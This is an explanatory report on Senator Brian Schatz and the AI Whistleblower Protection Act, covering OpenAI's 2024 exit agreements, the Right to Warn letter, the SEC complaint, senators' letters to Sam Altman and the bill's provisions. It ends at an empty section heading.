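# Brian Schatz and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

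## OpenAI's exit agreements and the gap in whistleblower law before July 2024

Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, became an original cosponsor of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) on 15 May 2025. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, sponsored the bill, which would protect people who work on artificial intelligence from punishment when they report dangers or lawbreaking. Ten months earlier, Schatz had led a letter from five senators to Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, about the company's treatment of employees and its safety promises. Both the letter and the bill followed a dispute in the spring of 2024 over the contracts OpenAI gave departing staff to sign.

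Schatz had worked on AI for several years by then. A press release from the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024) describes him as a senior member of the Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee. In 2018 he first introduced the AI in Government Act, a bipartisan bill to improve the federal government's own use of AI. In 2020 it became one of the first AI bills to pass into law. He then led bills on labelling AI-generated content, partly to protect against scams, and on using AI to forecast extreme weather. None of these bills dealt with the people who build AI systems or what their employers allow them to say.

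An original cosponsor signs on to a bill the day the sponsor introduces it. This shows public support but doesn't prove that the cosponsor wrote any of the text. The Senate then refers the bill to the committee responsible for its subject, which may hold hearings, amend the bill and send it to the full Senate, or take no action. Most bills never leave committee.

### How the exit agreements worked

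OpenAI, like many start-ups, paid its staff largely in equity, a stake in the company that "vests", or becomes the employee's own, on a schedule set out in the contract. Because OpenAI was a private company, employees could not sell their shares on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges so that employees can turn their shares into cash. Vox, whose reporter Kelsey Piper broke the story of the exit agreements on 17 May 2024, put OpenAI's value at about $80 billion. A departing employee's vested equity could be worth millions of dollars.

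In its separation letter, OpenAI gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of claims, ordinarily a promise not to sue, if they wanted to keep their vested equity. OpenAI's release came with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids an employee to reveal confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism of the company. Piper wrote in her first article, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that the ban on criticism lasted for life and that merely acknowledging the NDA's existence violated it. Former employees who signed and later spoke out could also lose their equity. Nearly everyone who knew the terms had promised not to mention them, which partly explains why outsiders learned of them so late.

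In two cases that Vox reviewed, the termination documents expired after seven days. When employees asked for more time to find a lawyer, company representatives resisted and warned that refusing to sign could affect their equity. One former employee turned down the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its threat, saying he would keep his units but could not take part in future tender offers. The change made little practical difference, because private-company equity is worth little to someone who cannot sell it, but OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken back vested equity. The incorporation documents of the holding company that managed the equity gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could join a tender offer and allowed it to reduce the holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening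 to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and forecast AI progress there, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million, while he put it at roughly $1.7 million in a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. He wrote online on 11 May that the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. By refusing to sign, he kept his right to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still limited what he could reveal.

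### What OpenAI withdrew in May 2024

Altman apologised the day after the first article, writing that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. A second Vox article, based on leaked documents, reported that he had signed the holding company's incorporation documents, which contained the clawback clauses, on 10 April 2023. His signature does not prove that he had read or remembered the clauses, but OpenAI did not respond when Vox asked whether the documents contradicted his account. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, acknowledged to employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company's team had noticed it about a month before the story broke.

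On 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former employees, saying it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). This applied whether or not the holder had signed, so it covered Kokotajlo. The company also removed the non-disparagement language from its standard exit paperwork and released former employees from the obligation "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also agreed not to disparage the employee.

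Some of the pressure remained. OpenAI made no binding commitment on tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. OpenAI also did not withdraw its confidentiality terms, which its employees objected to next.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name, including Kokotajlo. The four current OpenAI employees all signed anonymously, and Kokotajlo told the New York Times that they feared retaliation. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

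The signers started from who holds the information. AI companies know a great deal about the abilities and weaknesses of their systems that the public does not, they wrote, and have only weak obligations to share any of it with governments. Until effective government oversight exists, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements allow them to raise concerns only with the company that may be causing the problem. Whistleblower law did not solve this. "Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity," the signers wrote, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

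- to make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by holding back vested economic benefits;
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism, including criticism in public, so long as trade secrets stay protected;
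- not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last of these would have required the most of companies, since they would have had to tolerate disclosures that their contracts prohibit. The signers limited it by accepting that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed, and that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily.

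OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. She told the New York Times, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, that employees already had ways to express concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. Axios reported that OpenAI also pointed to its new Safety and Security Committee, led by board members and the company's own safety leaders. These channels were internal, while the letter's signers had asked for one that also reached regulators and an independent body. Kokotajlo said his group also wanted lawmakers to regulate the industry because it doubted that self-regulation would be enough.

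### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

On 1 July 2024 Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers, wrote to Gary Gensler, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), about their formal complaint against the company. The Washington Post made the story public on 13 July in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024).

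The complaint about AI safety went to the SEC because an agency rule prohibits companies from impeding people who want to tell it about possible securities violations, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explained. A contract can break that rule even if the company never enforces it. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) listed four alleged violations. The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC. Employees needed the company's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI barred them from disclosing agreements that themselves contained securities violations. And they had to waive the payments that Congress created to encourage whistleblowers. By mid-2025, the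 SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers, according to Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*.

The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained an NDA, make the company tell past and current employees of their right to report, and fine it for each improper agreement. OpenAI said it had already made "important changes" to its departure process to remove non-disparagement terms, according to a later Washington Post story carried by the Press Herald. Kohn had anticipated this reply by pointing to the SEC's first case of this kind, in 2015, when the agency sanctioned the engineering contractor KBR even though KBR had agreed to rewrite its clause and inform its employees.

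The four points remain allegations, and AIWI notes that nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC acted on them. They soon reached Congress. On 1 August 2024, Grassley (2024) cited both the complaint and the open letter when he wrote to Altman to ask for OpenAI's revised agreements.

### The gap in the law

Even a complete victory at the SEC would have protected only people reporting securities issues. An engineer who believed that a new model could help someone attack a power grid would have needed protection under a different law, and in most cases none applied.

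The United States has no single whistleblower statute. The broadest federal one is the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which is separate from the AI bill despite the similar name. The Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024) explains that the Act covers current employees, former employees and job applicants in the federal executive branch. It protects them when they disclose what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. It also protects disclosures of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if no one has broken a law. The Act does not cover workers at private AI companies.

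Congress has passed private-sector whistleblower laws industry by industry. The Institute for Law & AI's guide *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives railways and food processing as examples. Some of these laws cover dangerous conditions even when they break no rule. Most private-sector workers are covered by at least one such law, according to the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, but the technology industry has no statute of its own. Its employees must try to bring their case under a general law such as the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which allows only 30 days to file a retaliation claim.

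State law fills part of the gap. Most leading American AI developers are headquartered in California, where employers may not retaliate against workers who report a violation of any federal, state or local law, whether to a government agency or inside the company. LawAI calls that statute quite strong and the most important protection AI employees had, but it too requires a violation. Courts in many states also bar employers from firing people for reasons that violate clear public policy, but employees can seldom predict, even with a lawyer's help, whether a court will apply that doctrine to a particular warning about AI.

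Bullock and Arnold, who work at the same institute, describe a hypothetical company whose internal tests show that its new model, with a little manipulation by the user, will plan and carry out cyberattacks capable of crippling critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model anyway, with safeguards that its own staff think are easy to bypass, and publicly misstates the test results. An employee reports the real results in confidence to a government agency, and the company fires her. Whether she has any remedy depends on whether the company broke a law. Bullock and Arnold concede that some American criminal statutes are so broad that an inventive prosecutor might win a conviction after a disaster. But the employee has to decide whether to report before the disaster, when it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken a law. The bill that Schatz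 later cosponsored borrows the "substantial and specific danger" wording from the federal employees' law to cover cases like hers.

Trade secret law raises the same difficulty. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret to the government in confidence, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let companies acquire a competitor's secrets by hiring its staff, and could help hostile governments copy dangerous capabilities. If companies object on these grounds, LawAI suggests limiting protection to reports made to a designated government office that can keep them secure.

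Contracts such as OpenAI's further deter whistleblowers. American courts generally let adults sign away their rights, with exceptions for important public policies, and judges have sometimes refused to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower. Few people will risk a lawsuit, or a seven-figure sum in equity, to find out whether a court would protect them. OpenAI voluntarily gave up its non-disparagement terms in May 2024, under pressure from the press. Bullock and Arnold point out that the law still allowed OpenAI and every other AI company to propose such terms.

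## The July 2024 letter to Sam Altman and OpenAI's reply

On 22 July 2024, nine days after the Washington Post reported the SEC complaint, Schatz wrote to Altman with three fellow Democrats, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, Peter Welch of Vermont and Mark Warner of Virginia, and an independent, Angus King of Maine. The senators gave OpenAI until 13 August to answer twelve questions. Maui Now's *Schatz demands answers from OpenAI in controversial ChatGPT 'spring update'* reported that Schatz "led five lawmakers", but the five signers included him.

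### What the senators asked

In the U.S. Senate letter (2024), the five senators said that recent press reports had prompted them to write. They cited articles on the resignations of OpenAI's safety staff, the Right to Warn signers, the SEC complaint, a hack of the company, and the testing of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May.

The senators gave two main reasons for wanting answers. The first was public trust in a leading AI company, which they said depended on its governance, safety testing, employment practices and cybersecurity, and on whether it kept its promises. The second was national and economic security. OpenAI was working with national security and defence agencies on tools to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattack, and they wrote that "unsecure or otherwise vulnerable AI systems are not acceptable".

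Four of the twelve questions dealt with employees' freedom to speak. In question 2, the senators asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees. OpenAI had already released most former employees from these terms in May, so it could easily confirm this.

In Question 3, the senators also asked OpenAI to remove any other provision that it could use to penalise employees who publicly raised concerns, such as its ability to keep employees from selling their equity in tender offers. OpenAI's changes in May had left this financial pressure in place. If OpenAI refused, the senators wanted it to explain why and to describe what stopped it from using such provisions to discourage whistleblowers financially.

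In question 4, the senators asked about procedures for raising cybersecurity and safety concerns, and whether any employee had raised concerns about OpenAI's cybersecurity. In question 6, they cited OpenAI's Supplier Code of Conduct, which requires suppliers to forbid retaliation and give whistleblowers a way to report. They asked whether OpenAI followed the same rules and who received the reports.

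The other eight questions had little to do with employment contracts:

- Question 1 asked whether OpenAI would honour its promise to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research and, if not, what percentage it was dedicating.
- Question 5 asked how OpenAI would stop criminals or foreign adversaries from stealing its models, research or intellectual property.
- Questions 7 to 9 asked whether independent experts could test its systems before release and take part in its governance, and whether it would let US government agencies test its next foundation model, the general-purpose system on which it builds its products, before deployment.
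- Questions 10 to 12 asked what misuse OpenAI had found after releasing its latest models, whether it would publish retrospective assessments of their impact, and how it planned to meet the voluntary safety commitments that it and other AI companies had made to the White House in July 2023.

The senators asked OpenAI for information and voluntary commitments. They did not propose legislation or ask whether existing law protected the company's employees. Schatz described his aim in similar terms on 23 July, when he met Arati Prabhakar, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and spoke at a reception for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. In a statement from his office, he said that AI offered exciting possibilities but also "immense risk", and that companies had to hold up "their end of the bargain by following through on their safety commitments". His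 office listed whistleblower protection among the subjects of the letter, but Schatz did not mention it in the statement.

Stephen Kohn, the lawyer for the SEC whistleblowers, told the Washington Post that the senators' requests were "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect on employees, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). He wanted to know what OpenAI would do to become a company that welcomed oversight. Employees might still expect punishment for speaking out even if OpenAI withdrew every clause the senators objected to.

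### How OpenAI answered

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July, almost two weeks before the deadline. He gave a qualified yes to question 2. OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees, except in specific cases where the agreement was mutual (NDTV, 2024). OpenAI had made the same exception in May. Anyone with a mutual agreement could therefore still face enforcement for criticising OpenAI, including over safety. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said publicly that week that the company had voided non-disparagement provisions "for all current and former employees", according to the Press Herald, but did not mention the exception.

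Kwon did not answer question 3, which asked about OpenAI's separate power to exclude people from tender offers. He wrote instead that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so, whatever agreements the person had signed. OpenAI had already given that assurance in its May announcements.

Kwon was more forthcoming about internal reporting. He told the senators that OpenAI had introduced an anonymous "Integrity Line" in March 2024 for concerns about AI safety or violations of law and policy. (OpenAI's website gives the date as April.) He also said that the employee handbook prohibited retaliation and made clear that employees could report to any government agency. This largely answered questions 4 and 6, although the senators could not check the handbook's wording unless OpenAI gave them a copy. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts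 Democrats, quoted several of Kwon's answers in a U.S. Senate letter of 8 August 2024.

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first leading AI developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI, which campaigns for other companies to do the same. The policy lists the SEC and the California Attorney General's Office among the agencies to which employees may report. A later version treats AI safety concerns separately from misconduct, so employees can raise a danger even if nobody has broken a rule, though OpenAI can revise the policy.

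Kwon partly answered question 7, on outside testing, by writing that OpenAI had consulted more than 100 external experts to assess the risks of GPT-4o. The number does not show how much time the experts had or whether they could have delayed the release. An OpenAI representative had told the Washington Post that the company "squeezed" its safety testing of the model into a single week. Bourgeois said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful for its teams.

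Kwon pointed to the new Safety and Security Committee, which was reviewing OpenAI's processes. VentureBeat listed its leaders as Altman, board chair Bret Taylor, Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The senators had asked about independent experts on safe AI development, and none of these four was a safety researcher. Kwon also described a Deployment Safety Board, which would approve the release of models above a certain capability level.

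His answer to question 9, on government testing, contained the most new information. He said OpenAI was "moving towards an agreement" to give early access to its next model to the US AI Safety Institute, then a small federal body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The senators had asked for a commitment, but OpenAI was still negotiating. Altman announced the plan on X the next day.

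Neither NDTV nor VentureBeat reported an answer from OpenAI on whether employees had raised cybersecurity concerns, what misuse the company had found after releasing its models, or whether it would publish retrospective impact assessments. This is only weak evidence that Kwon did not address these points, because news reports of a long letter leave things out.

### The 20 percent promise

Kwon said that OpenAI continued to uphold the promise in question 1, but described it differently from how the senators had. The promise dated from July 2023, when OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. The company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute is processing power, chiefly from the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

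The senators asked about 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources without specifying a date. OpenAI had promised 20 percent of what it had secured by July 2023, which is a fixed amount. If its capacity later grew tenfold, that amount would be only 2 percent of the new total. Kwon kept to the narrower wording but described the purpose more broadly, writing that the promise had always covered safety work across the company and not just one team. The 2023 announcement partly supports him, since OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. However, OpenAI had promised the computing power for controlling superintelligent systems, and "safety" across a whole company can include much else, such as stopping a current chatbot from giving harmful answers.

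When the senators wrote, there was already evidence that OpenAI had not given its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised. Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, a Fortune article that the senators cited. All of them said that the team never got anything close to 20 percent of OpenAI's July 2023 capacity. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and teams could request extra "flex" capacity between budgets. Leadership routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.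 Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Most said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Altman, who soon returned. One said the team had been short of computing power from the start. The sources withheld their names because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both, so the exit agreements also made it harder for outsiders to learn whether OpenAI was keeping its promise.

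In April 2026 Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation, based partly on internal documents, which found that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware. An OpenAI representative replied "That's not, like, a thing" when the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a similar catastrophe.

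Together these accounts are strong evidence that OpenAI did not give the Superalignment team what it had led people to expect. It is harder to establish whether the company has broken the promise as Kwon described it. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of it in the fourth. The four years end in July 2027, and neither Kwon nor Altman said in 2024 how much OpenAI had allocated. Without that figure, the senators could not check the answer to their first question.

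### The letters from Grassley, Warren and Trahan

Chuck Grassley, who later sponsored the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, was already looking into OpenAI when Schatz's group sent its July 2024 letter. Whistleblowers had given his office their letter to the SEC, and his office shared it with the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Grassley said then that OpenAI's policies appeared to "cast a chilling effect" on whistleblowers. His staff spoke with the company and asked for records on 19 July, three days before the group's letter, and again on 29 July.

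In his own letter to Altman on 1 August, Grassley asked three questions, all much narrower than most of those from Schatz's group. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements, and requested copies of the new versions. He asked how many times since 2023 employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted each request. He also asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023, and the basis and outcome of each. He set a deadline of 15 August.

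Grassley's second question could have produced evidence that Schatz's group had not sought. A record of requests and refusals would have shown whether OpenAI had used the consent requirement that the SEC whistleblowers alleged. If there were no requests, employees might have been afraid to ask.

OpenAI responded through the press. Bourgeois said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any national, federal, state or local agency, and that the company had updated its documents after voiding the non-disparagement terms in May. This partly answered the first question but neither of the others. Grassley's spokesperson, Clare Slattery, said OpenAI had not yet provided the employment agreements his staff had requested. No formal written answer to his letter appears to be public. When Grassley introduced the whistleblower bill the following year, his office cited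 this letter as background.

Warren and Trahan wrote a week after Grassley, following up on Kwon's reply. They asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had penalised anyone who used it. They also asked which document would prevail if the handbook and an employee's signed agreement conflicted. Kwon had relied heavily on the handbook in his assurances, but a handbook that allows reports to the government offers little reassurance to someone whose contract forbids them.

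They also pressed Altman on testing, asking what level of capability would bring a model before the Deployment Safety Board and whether the AI Safety Institute would have authority to delay or stop a release. They asked about his personal investments in companies that did business with OpenAI, which they feared might give him a reason to release products too quickly. They asked for answers by 22 August.

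Warren and Trahan, unlike Schatz's group, said they wanted the answers partly to decide whether Congress needed to act to protect AI whistleblowers. They had introduced whistleblower bills for other fields, including one on COVID-19. They cited the letters from Schatz's group and from Grassley as signs of growing concern in both parties.

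## The bill Schatz cosponsored in May 2025 and the reasons he gave

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, on 15 May 2025, nine months after Warren and Trahan wrote to Altman. Its five original cosponsors were Democrats Chris Coons of Delaware, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Schatz, and Republicans Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley of Missouri. Schatz was the only one of the five who had signed the July 2024 letter.

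The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, according to Congress's official record of the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Grassley chaired the Judiciary Committee, so he did not control whether the bill got a hearing. On the same day, two California representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, introduced a companion bill in the House, H.R. 3460, also titled *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Its operative text is identical, and it went to the House Committee on Education and Workforce.

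### Who and what the bill would protect

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would forbid employers to retaliate against "covered individuals", meaning current and former employees and independent contractors. An employer is anyone engaged in commerce who pays a covered individual for work. That would include far more than AI companies, such as a hospital that uses AI to sort its patients or a bank that uses it to approve loans.

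Because the definition depends on payment, the bill leaves out some people who know a good deal about AI systems. Sayidali and colleagues point to academics and other outside researchers who test models without pay, and whose access a company can cut off when they find something inconvenient. Staff at independent testing organisations may examine an unreleased model under a partnership with its developer, but the bill would not protect them from the developer because the testing organisation employs them.

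A covered individual can report either an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". An AI security vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone, such as a foreign government or a domestic competitor, acquire "emerging" AI technology by theft or other means. The lapse qualifies even if no theft has happened. "Emerging" means the system at least roughly matches the state of the art at the time, so poor protection of an outdated model would not qualify.

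An AI violation can be a breach of any federal law or regulation in the development, deployment or use of AI. It can also be a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Under this second part of the definition, the employee doesn't need to identify a broken law, which addresses the Right to Warn signers' complaint. It would probably protect the employee in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, who told a government agency about a model's ability to attack critical infrastructure. Bullock and Arnold expect it would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms.

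The bill takes its danger standard from the federal employees' law but adds the words "failure to appropriately respond". In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object that this addition would require a whistleblower to show both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so a company could point to almost any measure it had taken, however superficial, and argue that the report was not protected.

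The bill's reasonable-belief test weakens this objection but does not remove it. The bill protects reports of conduct that the individual "reasonably believes" to be a vulnerability or violation, so an employee who was wrong about the danger, or about the company's response, would keep her protection if her belief had been reasonable. But she might know only part of what the company had done about a problem, and she would have to decide whether to report without knowing how a court would judge her belief.

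Reports that a company broke a state law or ignored its own safety rules may also fall outside the definitions. The only legal violations the bill covers are federal ones, although states have passed more AI laws than Congress has. An employee who reported a breach of California's AI safety law would have to show that it also involved a federal violation, a security vulnerability or a specific danger. An employee who reported that a company had ignored its own safety rules would have to show the same. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, argues that the bill should cover such cases and gives OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4o as an example.

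### Who may receive a report

The bill protects reports to the Attorney General, to regulators and law enforcement agencies, and to any member or committee of Congress. It also protects people who testify or assist in a government investigation. Within the company, an employee may report to a supervisor or to anyone else she reasonably believes has the authority to investigate or stop the misconduct. She does not have to report internally before going to the government.

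Journalists, campaign groups and the public are not on the list. Bullock and Arnold conclude that the bill probably would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. They consider this limit sensible because a broader law might let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. The Right to Warn signers had wanted an exception for employees who go public as a last resort, but the bill does not include one.

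The bill would bar employers from dismissing, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting or harassing someone for making a protected report, or discriminating against them "in any other manner" in the terms of their employment or "post-employment". The act of reporting must be lawful.

### How a case would proceed

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. The procedure for these complaints comes from section 42121(b) of title 49 of the United States Code, which Congress wrote for airline workers in 2000 as part of the *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* (AIR21).

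The borrowed procedure gives the employee 90 days after the retaliation to file a complaint with the Labor Department. This is three times as long as the Occupational Safety and Health Act allows, but still short for someone who has just lost a job and needs to find a lawyer. The bill's longer time limits, of three, six and ten years, apply only to lawsuits. Since an employee can sue only after filing a complaint, someone who missed the 90-day deadline would probably lose the right to sue as well.

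Under the bill's longer time limits, an employee may not sue more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after she learned, or should have learned, the important facts. Taken literally, this means her right to sue ends on the earlier of the two dates, but Gitau and colleagues read it as the later. The bill's final cutoff of ten years supports their reading, because it would serve no purpose if every claim expired after six.

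AIR21 also sets burdens of proof that favour the employee. She must show that her report was a "contributing factor" in the employer's action against her, but it need not be the only or main reason. The employer can then escape liability only by showing, with "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing if she had never reported. This is a higher standard than the usual civil one, which requires a party to show only that its account is more likely than not. A company that dismissed an engineer a week after her report, citing poor performance, would need strong evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

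The Labor Department has 60 days to investigate and decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe the complaint. If there is, it issues a preliminary order, which can require the employer to reinstate the employee. Either side then has 30 days to object and request a hearing, but an objection does not suspend a reinstatement order. The department must issue its final order within 120 days after the hearing ends.

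If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, and the employee has not delayed it in bad faith, she can take the case to a federal district court and ask for a jury. Many contested cases would probably reach this point, because the department's own deadlines add up to 210 days, not counting the hearing. The bill expressly applies the AIR21 burdens of proof to complaints at the Labor Department, but it sets no burden for cases in court. A judge might well use the same test, though the employer could argue for a stricter one.

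An employee who wins would get her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including her legal costs. The department or the court could add "any other appropriate remedy". The bill sets no fine for the employer and, as Luskin notes, offers whistleblowers no reward like those the SEC pays.

### What a successful claim might be worth

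Suppose an engineer who earns $300,000 a year at a leading AI company finds that it poorly protects its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. She tells a member of Congress, and the company fires her for it on 1 January.

The bill protects her because her report concerns a security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art system, and because Congress is a permitted recipient. She has until 1 April to complain to the Labor Department. If she files on 1 March and the department has not decided by late August, she can sue. She wins at the end of June the following year, 18 months after her dismissal.

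Her lost pay is $450,000, which is one and a half years at $300,000. The bill doubles this to $900,000, plus interest, damages and legal costs. She would receive less if she had found other work, because courts usually subtract what a dismissed employee earns elsewhere. If her new job paid $200,000 a year, she would have lost $150,000 over the 18 months, and the doubled sum would be $300,000.

The $900,000 is a substantial sum for the engineer but would matter much less to her employer. Gitau and colleagues write that annual revenue in the AI industry often exceeds $5 billion, and $900,000 is less than 0.02 percent of that. The award is also about half the equity Kokotajlo said he stood to lose. If much of the engineer's pay came as shares, her claim would depend on whether a court counted them as back pay, and Gitau and colleagues describe the case law on unvested equity as unsettled.

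### Schatz's reasons and those of the other sponsors

Schatz gave his reasons in two sentences, which Senator Chuck Grassley's office published in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. He said that AI was developing at "breakneck speed" and that "we need to know about the risks that come with it". He said the bill would protect whistleblowers from retaliation when they reported "significant dangers, security failures, or breaches of the law". Schatz does not appear to have made a longer public statement about the bill.

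His second sentence accurately summarizes the bill. Dangers and breaches of the law correspond to the two parts of an AI violation, and security failures correspond to an AI security vulnerability. In his first sentence, he argues that people outside the companies need to know the risks, and that employees are more likely to tell them if the law protects their jobs. He did not mention OpenAI, exit agreements or any particular whistleblower.

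In a statement issued the day after the letter, Schatz had emphasized companies' own safety commitments (Senator Brian Schatz's office, 2024). By May 2025 he was supporting a bill that would help employees report companies that fell short. The two positions are compatible, but in his brief statement on the bill he did not say whether OpenAI's answers had persuaded him that voluntary commitments were not enough.

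Senator Chris Coons made a similar argument about information at greater length, saying he had long worried about how much more technology companies knew about the harms of their products than regulators, independent researchers and the public did. A press release from his office, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), connected the bill to his Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, another bipartisan bill meant to reveal what technology companies know about their products' dangers. The release, dated 2 June, quotes Coons and Grassley but lists Schatz only as a cosponsor.

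Grassley spoke more about the whistleblowers themselves. When he introduced the bill, he said that too many people working in AI felt unable to speak up and that whistleblowers were one of the best ways for Congress to keep pace with the industry. In an interview that his office published as *Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview*, he said that AI whistleblowers had come to him wanting to expose things that "aren't right". He also addressed a possible objection from business, saying that he believed in free enterprise but that government had a legitimate role as its referee, and that the bill would not end companies' right to confidentiality.

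The bill reflects Grassley's career-long interest in protecting whistleblowers. He worked on the 1986 revision of the False Claims Act, which encourages people to report fraud against the government. He and Senator Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, later wrote the whistleblower provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the corporate fraud law passed after the energy company Enron collapsed. In his 2024 letter to Altman, Grassley wrote that he had been warning about restrictive NDAs for more than a decade.

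Obernolte, the House sponsor, cited national security, saying that people who found potential threats had to be able to speak without fear of retaliation. According to Bullock and Arnold, he was also the main backer of a proposal in Congress at the time to stop states from regulating AI. They say the bill appealed to such different politicians because it demands so little of companies. An employer could comply just by not punishing people who made lawful reports, and would not have to test a model, register it or delay its release.

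Six advocacy groups endorsed the bill when Grassley introduced it. One was the National Whistleblower Center, whose chairman is Stephen Kohn, the lawyer in the SEC complaint. Kohn had found the July 2024 letter insufficient, but said the bill "answers the call" to protect AI employees.

### How the bill compares with the July 2024 letter

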